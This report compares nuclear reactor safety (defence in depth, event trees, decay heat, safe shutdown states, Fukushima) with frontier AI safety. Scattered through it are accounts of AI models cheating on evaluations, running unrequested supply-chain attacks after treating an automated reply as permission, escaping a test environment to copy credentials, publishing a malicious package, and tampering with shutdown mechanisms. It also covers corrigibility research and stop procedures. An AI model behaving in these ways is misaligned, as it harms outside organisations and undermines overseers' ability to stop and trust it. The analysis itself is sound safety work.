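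Another reply is that engineers can use a reliable pattern before anyone can explain it. When METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and described the result as on-trend. Patterns like this give developers some warning of how capable the next model will be, but they are less useful for predicting how it will behave. A forecast of Sol's time horizon could have been accurate and still not have predicted that Sol would cheat so often that METR could not check the forecast.

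A third reply is that early reactors also ran on incomplete knowledge, and their builders made up for it with small experiments and wide margins. Even *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* concedes that Fermi could have been wrong. It mentions the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, which had three times the expected yield because its designers wrongly thought that one form of lithium would not take part in the reaction. Fermi kept his experiment at very low power, and his k of 1.0006 used less than a tenth of the reactivity needed for prompt criticality, so he had room for error if he misjudged a detail.

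AI developers can copy part of this approach by testing smaller models first and extending access gradually. The difficulty is deciding how wide the margin should be. Fermi knew which quantity he had to keep low and roughly where the danger began. Anthropic lacked such knowledge and dropped its sixfold buffer. A sixfold margin measured in METR's hours would be smaller than the gap between the lowest and highest estimates for Sol.

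## Can the ways an AI system fails be listed and bounded?

A reactor can fail in more ways than anyone could analyse one by one, even with a good model of its physics. Designers make the problem manageable by listing the events that could start an accident, grouping similar ones, and calculating the maximum amount of radioactive material that could escape. Each step relies on a property of reactors that an AI system may not have.

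### How designers bound a reactor accident

Reactor designers start by listing postulated initiating events, which are the equipment failures, human errors and outside hazards that they assume could disturb the plant. They cannot prove that the list is complete, but they can check it systematically by asking what might defeat each of the plant's three safety functions (controlling the power, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material). Radioactive material can reach the public only if the plant loses at least one of these functions.

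The IAEA's method for assessing defence in depth uses diagrams called objective trees to list the ways each level of defence can fail. Each tree starts with the objective of one level, then branches down to the safety functions it depends on, the challenges to those functions, the mechanisms that could cause each challenge, and the provisions that prevent each mechanism. A mechanism with no provision under it is a gap. The method gives no guidance on how serious a gap is, and a mechanism that nobody has thought of will not appear in the tree.

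Analysts shorten the work by grouping similar accidents. A pipe could break in hundreds of places, and the break could be any size, but for each safety feature only the most demanding case matters, which the IAEA calls its design basis accident. A large break determines how much water the emergency pumps must deliver, while a small break leaves the pressure high and so determines the pressure some of them must pump against. Analysts also assume further failures on top of the first. If the plant can handle the worst case in a group, it should handle the milder ones.

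Grouping failures can also mislead. Before 1979, designers and regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the stuck valve at Three Mile Island acted like a small break.

A reactor accident can't release more radioactive material than the plant contains, an amount called the radioactive inventory. Splitting about one gram of uranium produces a megawatt of heat for a day, so a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of heat makes about 3 kilograms of fission products a day, or roughly a tonne a year. Some of these stop accumulating quite soon. Iodine-131, for example, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so after a month or two it decays as fast as the reactor makes it. Engineers can calculate the whole inventory, and therefore the largest possible release, for any day of operation. The damage from an accident has no such limit, because it also depends on the wind, the number of people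 nearby and how the authorities respond.

### Accidents that later levels could not handle

Practical elimination applies to releases that are too large or too early for Level 5 to handle. But the IAEA lets designers plan for a late containment failure, as long as the public would need only protective measures limited in area and time.

The strongest way to rule out an accident is to show that it is physically impossible. Hydrogen cannot burn in a containment full of nitrogen, for example, because there is no oxygen. Showing with high confidence that an accident sequence is extremely unlikely is a weaker argument. For instance, molten fuel could spray into the containment if it broke through a reactor vessel still under high pressure, so designers add valves that let operators lower the pressure first. This argument depends on the valves, the operators and the analysis all being reliable.

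### An event tree and the historical record

An event tree starts with one initiating event and branches each time a protection either works or fails. Suppose that an event happens once in ten years, the control systems fail to correct it 1 time in 10, the safety systems then fail 1 time in 1,000, and the containment fails in 1 core melt out of 10:

| Outcome | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
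| Control systems restore normal operation | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Safety systems stop the accident | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.999 | about 0.01 |
| Core damage, but the containment holds | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Core damage and a large release | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |

The last two rows add up to 10⁻⁵ a year, or one case of core damage in 100,000 years. This event alone would bring a future plant to its limit, because the targets cover all causes together. The IAEA's 1999 target for existing plants is looser, at less than about 10⁻⁴ a year, with large releases at least ten times rarer. Ten events with this much risk would therefore bring an existing plant to its limit.

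The historical record is worse than the targets. Two well-known core melts, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, occurred at power plants in the roughly 8,700 reactor-years up to 1999. The rate was therefore about one per 4,400 reactor-years, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Two accidents are too few to show that the true rate was above 10⁻⁴, since a rate of exactly 10⁻⁴ would produce two or more about 22% of the time. A rate of 10⁻⁵ would do so less than 0.5% of the time.

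Five reactor cores have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, three of them at Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one per 6,700 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. These counts include old designs and leave out less severe fuel damage. In 1999 the IAEA judged that improvements after earlier accidents had made core damage less likely, but it based this mainly on safety assessments, which use the same kind of analysis as the event tree.

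An event tree can include only the failures its authors know about. The designers of Chernobyl did not allow for a shutdown that raised the power, and the tsunami at Fukushima was too high for the plant's defences. Calculated frequencies are still useful for comparing designs and finding weak points, but they are less reliable as forecasts.

### Lists of AI hazards

AI developers also start from a list, but they choose its entries differently. Bengio and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of a dozen companies and found that most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. In the versions compared, Meta's framework covered two areas of risk and NVIDIA's covered four, including persuasion and large-scale discrimination. In 2025 several companies added sections on manipulation, misalignment, or models that copy themselves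 and adapt. Unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent receive less attention.

Companies reasonably start with the most dangerous uses, but each selects its own areas of concern, and there is no equivalent of the three reactor safety functions to show what is missing. A fraud, a cyberattack and a wrong medical answer can each hurt someone without passing through any common physical stage.

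Ee and colleagues see this as a reason not to copy the nuclear scheme directly. Most reactors follow a small number of well-understood designs, and their accidents typically progress from core melt to the spread of radioactive material. AI systems vary far more in their designs and in how they fail. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* adds that developers cannot test a general-purpose system in every situation where people will use it. People speak thousands of languages, for example, and safety training can be less effective in those that were rare in the training data.

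The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has shown how much evaluators can learn from past failures. It tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before OpenAI released it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside the scope of the test. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI then changed the instructions to limit the test to named parts of the local environment, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

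Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that it was probably automated. A designer who listed only technical faults would probably have missed this failure, because the request and the reply were both delivered correctly.

The result has important limits because AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, and signs of a simulation may have changed the model's behavior. AISI concluded that information from earlier incidents is valuable for testing new models, but that finding failures not seen in earlier models remains "an urgent and open technical question".

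Layers of safeguards can still help when the list of possible failures is incomplete, and Ee and colleagues regard uncertainty about what might go wrong as one reason to use them. A safeguard that responds to effects can catch some failures that nobody listed, although its designers must still decide which effects to look for. For example, reactor crews can restore cooling without knowing why it failed, and an AI monitor can flag an agent's unauthorised access whatever its cause.

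### Putting a number on failure

The event tree also needs a failure rate for each layer. Engineers can estimate how often mechanical equipment wears out by testing many similar parts. Ee and colleagues cite the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf's argument that software is different because its failures are systematic, meaning they come from problems in the system as a whole rather than from individual components breaking at random. A programming error is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur.

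A backup copy of a program helps much less than a second pump. If two pumps each fail 1 time in 100 for unrelated reasons, both will fail together 1 time in 10,000. Two copies of the same program contain the same errors, so an input that defeats one will usually defeat the other. Different AI safeguards may share weaknesses too, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns.

Systematic failures can still have a measurable frequency. An evaluator can run a model many times on a fixed set of tasks and count the failures. If 3,000 runs produce none, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate on those tasks is below 1 in 1,000. That confidence does not carry over to new tasks, new instructions or a new version of the model.

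The published rates for OpenAI's models depend heavily on the test. AISI found that Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was also significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. Both sets of results may be correct, because AISI counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as a willingness to attack, while OpenAI studied more ordinary work. But the two sources disagree about which model is safer, and an analyst would have to decide which rate to put in the tree.

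In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Sol tried to cheat by taking out-of-scope or forbidden actions in 12.6% of runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and reports that every model AISI tested cheated at least sometimes. These figures help compare models under the same conditions, but they are not constants like the failure rate of a well-tested valve.

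The starting frequency matters as well. The reactor in the example had an initiating event once in ten years. Suppose instead that a developer's agents, all together, begin one harmful action a day, and that the first two layers are as reliable as the reactor's:

365 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0365 per year

Both layers would fail together about once in 27 years, instead of once in 100,000 years. A developer that runs millions of tasks needs either much stronger layers or far fewer harmful actions to begin with.

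Most developers do not attempt such a calculation. The 2025 report noted that nuclear regulators may require operators to show that the estimated risks of certain events stay below a set limit. A public body can then decide how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders can see its decision. The report added that this requirement was not yet typical for general-purpose AI, and the 2026 edition found that companies' frameworks still typically had no explicit numerical limits on risk.

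### Limiting what a system can reach

Multiplying probabilities gives a measure of risk only if the analyst also knows how bad the outcome could be. The amount of radioactive material in a reactor limits the harm an accident can do, but a model's weights set no such limit, because the same model might run one harmless conversation or thousands of agents with access to company computers. The 2025 report warns that a flaw in a widely used system can affect many users at once, and that the effects can be practically irreversible.

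Developers could try to rule out the worst outcomes, as reactor designers do with practical elimination. The 2025 report describes a safety case that would show that a system is incapable of causing an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. This would be strong evidence because it would not depend on the model behaving well. Such a case becomes harder to make as models improve. OpenAI can no longer make it for Astra and cyberattacks, because it concluded that the model meets its Critical threshold.

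The remaining argument is that a capable model will not cause the outcome. According to the 2025 report, computer scientists cannot currently guarantee that a given system will not do a given thing. AI developers therefore have little basis for the "high confidence" that practical elimination requires when an accident is physically possible.

Permissions offer a more practical limit. An agent that can read only one database of 10,000 records can leak at most those records, and an agent with a $500 spending limit cannot spend $5,000. The developer or customer can analyse the deployed system, with its particular accounts and tools, instead of trying to bound everything the model might do anywhere. The permissions are, in effect, the system's equivalent of a reactor's inventory of radioactive material.

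An AISI test in July shows why a system's access matters. In 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions across 10 runs. Scientific American reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their sandboxes. The agents contacted real people, although AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Without internet access, they could not have reached the public.

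A limit of this kind is less certain than a reactor's inventory, because the software that enforces it may have flaws. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that had no direct connection to the internet. AISI expects that isolation may become less reliable as models get better at escaping. Bengio and colleagues point out that isolation also makes an agent less useful, because the agent cannot do some tasks directly. The developer cannot set permissions at all for a model with published weights.

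Permissions therefore work best for narrow jobs. A customer can list everything that an invoice-processing agent can change. An agent with broad access to a company's email, code and passwords can change much more, and the customer may not know everything those passwords give access to.

### Planning against an intelligent attacker

A pipe does not look for the weakest part of a plant, but an attacker does. Suppose that a filter misses 1 harmful request in 1,000, and that someone can keep trying different versions. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is:

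1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A skilled attacker will do better by learning from each refusal. The developer can reduce the risk by closing accounts that make repeated attempts, but the filter's average failure rate is still a poor guide to how well it will resist a determined attacker. Ee and colleagues cite such attackers as one of the main reasons to use cybersecurity as the model for AI.

Nuclear operators also have to plan for attackers. They design a plant's security around a design basis threat, which describes the attackers the plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and skills and whether an employee is helping them. A government authority defines this threat and usually keeps the details secret. In the United States, the NRC tests security at each plant with a mock attack at least every three years. US operators do not have to protect a plant against attack by an enemy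 state, which is the government's responsibility. Like a design basis accident, a design basis threat limits what the operator must plan for, and it makes clear where someone else has to take over.

*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how the protection works. Operators restrict information that would help someone plan an attack. Cameras and computer monitoring detect attacks, and barriers delay the attackers until help arrives. The delay helps only if someone has noticed the attack and can respond in time.

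The nuclear field's scheme for defending against attackers is less developed than its scheme for accidents. Gregoire argues in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that the layers of physical protection are not independent, because detection and delay are effective only if there is a response. He finds no security guidance on independent levels comparable to the guidance for safety, and he proposes objectives for all five levels. AI developers can borrow the idea of a defined threat from nuclear security, but it has no finished five-level model for them to adopt.

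A design basis threat for misuse of AI would state the skill, money, time and inside help that an attacker might have. Anthropic's first threshold includes part of this by referring to people with basic technical training. OpenAI wants its safeguards for Astra to cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. For unauthorised actions by the model, the threat description would have to include the model's abilities, which change with every release.

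Such a description can quickly become outdated. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break through its defences. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

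AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the institute as saying the models identified attack paths "that we did not intentionally place". One weakness, an error in the network's setup, gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The error remained even though a security company had helped build the network and the National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design.

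The test does not show that these models could break into any well-protected company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made it easier: the models' safeguards were off, one of the usual Windows protections was disabled, and nobody was watching for an attack or responding to one. The models' median times, 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, would have left a human security team time to detect and respond to the attack, and the team might have stopped it. The simulation omitted detection and response, which are both parts of a nuclear security plan.

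### Harm without an initiating event

Layered defence also has a gap that better lists of failures would not close. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* said that defence in depth focuses on accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and is "not generally sufficient" for more complex systemic risks. These are harms from the widespread use of AI across society, such as disruption of the job market. The 2026 edition is milder, saying that layered measures may play less of a role in managing these risks.

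Such a harm may have no initiating event. If thousands of employers each use a reliable AI system as its developer intended, many people could lose their jobs even though no system has failed, and monitors would have no fault to detect. For these risks, Bengio and colleagues turn to measures that make society more resilient.

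## Is there a safe shutdown state for an AI system?

A stop button is little help against harms like widespread job losses, because no system has failed and nobody would know when to press it. Switching off an agent seems the obvious response when it is plainly doing damage. Operators can shut down a nuclear reactor within seconds, but its fuel stays dangerous for a long time afterwards.

### What a reactor trip leaves behind

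A reactor trip, or scram, is the rapid insertion of the control rods to end the chain reaction. The protection system triggers it when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit, and operators can trigger it by hand. In a typical pressurized water reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. If the current stops, the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a power failure stops the chain reaction.

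Delayed neutrons keep a little fission going for the next few minutes. After that, nearly all the remaining heat is decay heat, which no control rod can affect. A common approximation, which goes back to work by the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner in the 1940s, is:

P/P₀ = 0.066 [t⁻⁰·² − (t + T)⁻⁰·²]

P is the decay heat, P₀ the reactor's power before the trip, t the time since the trip and T the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The second term is there because a reactor that has run only briefly has built up fewer long-lived fission products. For a reactor that has run for a year (about 31.6 million seconds), the result one hour after the trip is:

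0.066 × (0.194 − 0.032) ≈ 0.011

For a core that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, the formula gives:

| Time after the trip | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | about 6% | about 190 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4 MW |

The formula works best between about ten seconds and 100 days, so the first row is only a rough guide.

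Decay heat of 32 megawatts can boil away about 50 tonnes of water an hour. Over the first day, the core gives off as much heat as it would in nine minutes at full power, enough to boil away more than 700 tonnes. With the plant shut down, the cooling pumps need power from the grid, diesel generators or batteries. At Three Mile Island, the control rods dropped within seconds, but the core still melted. Three cores at Fukushima also melted after their reactors had tripped successfully.

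### Controlled states and safe states

A trip does not end the hazard, so designers need to define what would. The IAEA added definitions of two plant states after an accident or an expected disturbance to its design standard, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012). In a controlled state, the plant can perform the fundamental safety functions long enough for staff to bring it to a safe state. In a safe state, the chain reaction has stopped and the plant can keep performing those functions stably for a long time.

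A pipe break shows why the IAEA needs both terms. At many plants, emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank. While the tank lasts, the core is covered and the plant is in a controlled state. For cooling to continue for weeks, the pumps must switch before the tank runs dry to collecting the spilled water from the bottom of the containment, cooling it and recirculating it.

Keeping the chain reaction stopped may also take further work. Reactivity falls as a reactor heats up, but rises again as it cools. It also rises over the following days as xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, decays. Operators of pressurized water reactors therefore add boron to the cooling water to prevent the reaction from restarting. A reactor's safe state still depends on working equipment and on people who look after it.

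### How long people have to respond

Water and metal take time to heat up. At 32 megawatts, for example, warming 300 tonnes of water by 100°C takes roughly an hour. Staff therefore usually have time to act before core damage becomes unavoidable. The IAEA's advisers want staff to use that time first to restore the lost safety functions, and only then to concentrate on limiting the consequences. Even if staff cannot stop the damage, delaying it gives the authorities more time to protect the public.

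The advisers do not rely on quick human reactions, because automatic systems handle the first phase of an accident. Given time and enough information, people can then deal with situations that nobody planned for. Some accidents are too fast for this, such as Chernobyl, where the final surge of power was over in seconds.

AI agents have no comparable delay between a wrong decision and its effects. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions from its July attack, spread over about four days, or about one every 20 seconds. OpenAI's August procedure allows up to an hour between a monitor's finding and a pause, which is time for about 180 actions at that rate. OpenAI's Control Room tool takes 35 seconds after a stop order, which is time for one or two actions, and a single action that publishes a password may do unacceptable harm.

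Speed was not the main problem in July, however. OpenAI's staff had weeks of warning signs but misjudged them.

Developers can also build in delay. A bank could hold an agent's payments for an hour before releasing them, or a company could limit how many files an agent may change in a minute. Such limits give people time to respond, roughly as a large mass of water does in a reactor by slowing the rise in temperature. They also make the agent slower, which removes part of the reason for using one.

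### Leveson's argument about safe states

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the nuclear approach depends on reactors having a safe state to return to, which is unusual. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) argues that no other industry relies in the same way on barriers and a return to a safe state. An aircraft in flight often has no such state, since its crew cannot turn everything off. Aircraft designers therefore concentrate on reliable parts, backup systems and the ability to keep flying after a fault. They also give crews prepared procedures for emergencies that leave too little time or information to work out a response.

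Leveson argues that each industry's safety methods grew out of its own hazards and history, so a method that works in one may not suit another. Chemical plants can shut down, but she notes that starting and stopping them has become especially complex and dangerous. American military engineers working on missiles and nuclear weapons faced accidents so serious that they tried to design out hazards from the start. Ee and colleagues cite Leveson's point about safe states among their reasons for not copying the nuclear scheme directly for frontier AI.

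The ability to move to a safe state is probably not unique to nuclear reactors. Leveson's list of general design methods includes moving a system back to a safe or safer state, and railway signals commonly turn red when they fail, which stops the trains. But the five levels of reactor safety depend heavily on this ability. Level 2 is meant to return the plant to normal operation, while Levels 3 and 4 are meant to bring it to a stable shutdown. If stopping made matters worse, much of the equipment at those levels would have no clear purpose.

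Whether an AI system is more like a reactor or an aircraft depends on what it is doing. A chatbot can stop mid-sentence without hurting anyone. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new server is more like an aircraft, because a sudden stop could leave doctors without usable records on either server.

Leveson's first priority is to design the hazard out. In the second case, the agent could work on a copy of the records while the hospital keeps using the old system, and the hospital would switch over only after checking the copy. Someone could then stop the agent at any point before the switch without disrupting care.

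### Five meanings of "shutdown"

"Shutting down" an AI system can mean several things, and a developer may be able to do one of them completely but have no way to do another.

| Meaning | Is it possible? | How fast? | What remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run | Yes, on computers the developer controls | Seconds to hours | The weights, unfinished work and anything the agent started elsewhere |
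| Withdrawing a model | Yes, if the developer hosts it | Minutes for customers' access; days to find every internal copy | The weights, and customers who relied on the model |
| Deleting the weights | Yes, but completeness is hard to prove | Hours to days | Forgotten backups and the means to train a similar model |
| Recovering stolen or published copies | Not reliably | No predictable time | Every copy that nobody has found |
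| Undoing effects in the world | Sometimes | From minutes to never | Leaked information and harm already done |

Stopping a run is the closest match to a reactor trip. The computer stops calculating, and the agent takes no further steps. But the agent may have scheduled a program on another machine, created an account or left notes that a second agent can use. Responders have to look for these separately. In July, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping runs, far longer than the computers needed to stop.

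Withdrawing a model prevents new runs. The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example. A suspension leaves the weights intact, so the developer can restore the model later. A sudden withdrawal can cause harm if customers have built the model into their own services and have no replacement ready, so a careful developer would keep an older, well-tested version available.

Inside the company, finding every running copy can take days, as it did for OpenAI in July.

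Deletion goes further, because nobody can restart a model whose weights no longer exist. Overwriting a file is easy, but a large developer may have backups, saved versions from different stages of training and modified models made from the original. If the developer has encrypted every copy with one key, it can make them all unreadable at once by destroying the key. It would still have the training data and the code, so it could train a similar model at great expense. Deletion also destroys evidence, because investigators may need to run the model again to learn why it misbehaved.

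Copies outside the company are much harder to deal with. A website can remove published weights within hours, but people who have downloaded them keep their files. A thief who returns a stolen disk may have copied it first. Investigators can weigh recovered stolen nuclear fuel to work out how much is still missing, but they can't tell from one recovered computer file how many other copies exist.

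Even a developer that controls every copy of an agent cannot simply reverse what the agent has done. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In one case, the model Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download Python code. The package ran on 15 outside systems.

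Shutting down Mythos 5 could not stop a program already on other people's computers. Removing a package from PyPI prevents new downloads from there, but the owners of affected systems still have to find and delete the installed copies and check what the code did. They may also have to replace passwords it could have read. The developer can warn them but usually has no right or ability to do this work on their machines.

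Shutting down an AI system or a reactor prevents further harm, but repairing the harm already done is a separate task. After shutting down an AI system, a company can restore a deleted file from a backup, refund a payment or cancel a stolen password, but it cannot make someone forget a private message. Similarly, shutting down a reactor after a release does not remove the caesium that has settled on nearby farms.

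### The "safe state" in European law

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". The requirement applies once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, and only as far as it is appropriate and proportionate.

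This goes further than the guidance that Ee and colleagues reproduce from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework. That guidance calls for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results do not match its intended use, but it does not specify what state the system should be in afterwards.

The AI Act does not define "safe state" either. For a narrow system, the meaning may be clear enough. If software that ranks job applicants stops, a recruiter can read the applications instead. Stopping a machine may take several steps. Designers of industrial machinery distinguish between cutting the power immediately and stopping the moving parts first, because a robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding.

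The Act is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent. It classifies systems as high-risk mainly by use, such as selecting job applicants or helping to run critical infrastructure, so capability alone does not make an agent high-risk. It also covers some safety components of regulated products. A customer who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use that its provider did not intend can take on the provider's duties, including the duty to make a safe stop possible.

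If an agent were in a safe state as soon as it stopped running, every halt would be safe and the last four words would add nothing. The hospital's half-moved records would also count as a safe result. A provider could still argue for this reading, since the article refers to the system and not to its surroundings.

The IAEA's definitions of a controlled state and a safe state suggest a more useful way to think about shutting down an AI agent. The agent would be in a controlled state once it could take no new action, staff had suspended its passwords and they had a list of its unfinished tasks. It would reach a safe state once somebody had completed, reversed or taken over each of those tasks, and nothing the agent had started was still running unsupervised. The people in charge could then leave the system in that state for as long as necessary.

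An invoice-processing agent could meet this standard because its customer knows which payments it can make and how to reverse them. The provider of a general-purpose agent cannot list in advance everything the agent might do and how to undo it. The provider can supply the stop mechanism and a record of the agent's actions, but the customer has to define a safe state for each job before assigning it. For some jobs, such as controlling equipment that must never stop, a person or a simpler program may have to be ready to take over.

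### Agents that let people stop them

A stop button also has to work when the agent could interfere with it. In published tests, some models have tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. An agent rewarded only for finished work may avoid shutdown just to finish, even if it has no fear or wish to survive.

Researchers have looked for designs without this incentive. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015) lists the conditions such an agent should meet: it should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and make sure that any new agents it builds behave the same way. One proposal in the paper adjusts the agent's rewards so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent then has no reason to block the button, but also no reason to keep it working. None of the proposals considered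 in the paper met all the conditions.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) took another approach in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their agent is unsure whether its plan is what a person wants, and treats the person's decision as information. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance that it would cost them 20. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of:

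0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the person knows which case is true and stops only the harmful plan, leaving them in control of the switch is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent therefore does better by letting the person decide.

The argument depends on the agent's uncertainty and on the person's judgment. An agent that is sure its plan is good gains nothing by waiting. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of waiting in this example falls to 8 − 12e. When e is above one third, the agent does better by acting alone. A confused operator could therefore weaken the agent's reason to accept a shutdown when one is needed.

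*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses a different problem, in which repeated interruptions teach an agent to avoid them. It shows that interruptions don't affect what some standard learning methods learn in the long run, and that others can be modified so that the same is true of them.

All three works analyse agents with precisely defined rewards, whereas a frontier model's tendencies come from its training. Developers can train a model to accept shutdown and then test it, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere. Developers therefore have good reason to put the stop mechanism in equipment that the model cannot reach, as reactor designers do with their protection systems, and to treat training the model to cooperate as an additional protection.

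### No decay heat

AI has one clear advantage over a reactor, which is that a stopped computation produces nothing further and the weights can stay on a disk for years without pumps, water or staff to keep them stable. Cutting the electricity is a way to shut down a model in a single data centre, whereas losing electricity is among the most serious threats to a reactor because it can stop the cooling.

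A training run is easier to shut down safely than a reactor if it has no outside connections, no copies of its weights have been stolen and nobody depends on its results. Stopping it brings it directly to a safe state, with no controlled state in between. The weights still need protection from theft, much as used fuel needs guarding, but the developer can delete them if it decides they are too dangerous to keep. Nuclear operators have no such option with used fuel.

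The advantage shrinks once the model has effects outside its own computers. OpenAI's test environment in July was supposed to be isolated, so stopping the runs should have been enough, but the agents had already copied private code and credentials from Hugging Face by the time responders stopped them. An agent in ordinary use may be allowed to send messages, move money and install software from the start, so its operators need a plan for reversing or taking over that work as well as a way to stop the computer.

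## Do the layers fail independently of one another?

Two layers are independent when the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. A stop procedure is most useful if it still works after the earlier layers have failed. If the same flaw defeats a filter, misleads the monitor and delays the stop order, the developer has much less protection than three independent layers would provide.

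### The arithmetic

Two independent protections that each fail 1 time in 100, like the two pumps in the earlier example, fail together 1 time in 10,000. Event trees use this same product rule when their branches are independent. The rule can make weak layers look very strong in combination. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the techniques are independent, all ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, they all fail together 1 time in 10, and nine of them add no protection beyond the first.

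Most real protections are somewhere in between. Nuclear risk analysts have used a simple description of this middle ground, the beta-factor model, since the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction β of each protection's failures come from a cause that disables its partner too. (This β has nothing to do with the delayed neutrons that share the letter.) If each protection fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately:

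(1 − β)²p² + βp

The first term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers the shared cause. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is:

0.81 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00108

The probability that the protections fail together is about 1 in 900, some eleven times what the product rule gives. The shared cause accounts for more than 90% of that probability, although it causes only a tenth of each protection's failures.

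Adding more layers of the same kind then helps very little, if the shared cause disables them all:

| Layers | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A single accident can disable several safety layers at once. In 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. Ee and colleagues recount that one of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, and the break-up of the aircraft made two others ineffective. Only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a detonation.

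### Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had six boiling water reactors. On 11 March 2011, Units 1 to 3 were running and Units 4 to 6 were shut down for inspection. At 14:46 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck about 180 km offshore. The three running reactors shut down automatically. The shaking also cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and 12 of its 13 emergency diesel generators started; the other was out of service for maintenance. Up to this point the plant had responded as its designers intended.

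The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the seawall, designed for 5.5 metres, held it back. The second came ten minutes later and reached 14 to 15 metres, according to the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was only 10 metres above the sea. The water and debris affected almost everything the staff would need:

| Protection | What happened to it |
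|---|---|
| Seawater pumps, which carried heat to the ocean and cooled most of the generators | The wave wrecked them on the shore |
| Water-cooled diesel generators | They lost their cooling water, and some also stood in flooded basements |
| Air-cooled diesel generators for Units 2 and 4 | The engines survived, but the switchgear that distributed their power flooded |
| Batteries, designed to last eight hours | Units 1, 2 and 4 lost battery power within about 15 minutes |
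| Control-room instruments | Those for Units 1 and 2 went dead with the batteries |
| Fire engines that could pump water into a reactor | The wave damaged one of the three, and a broken road cut off another |

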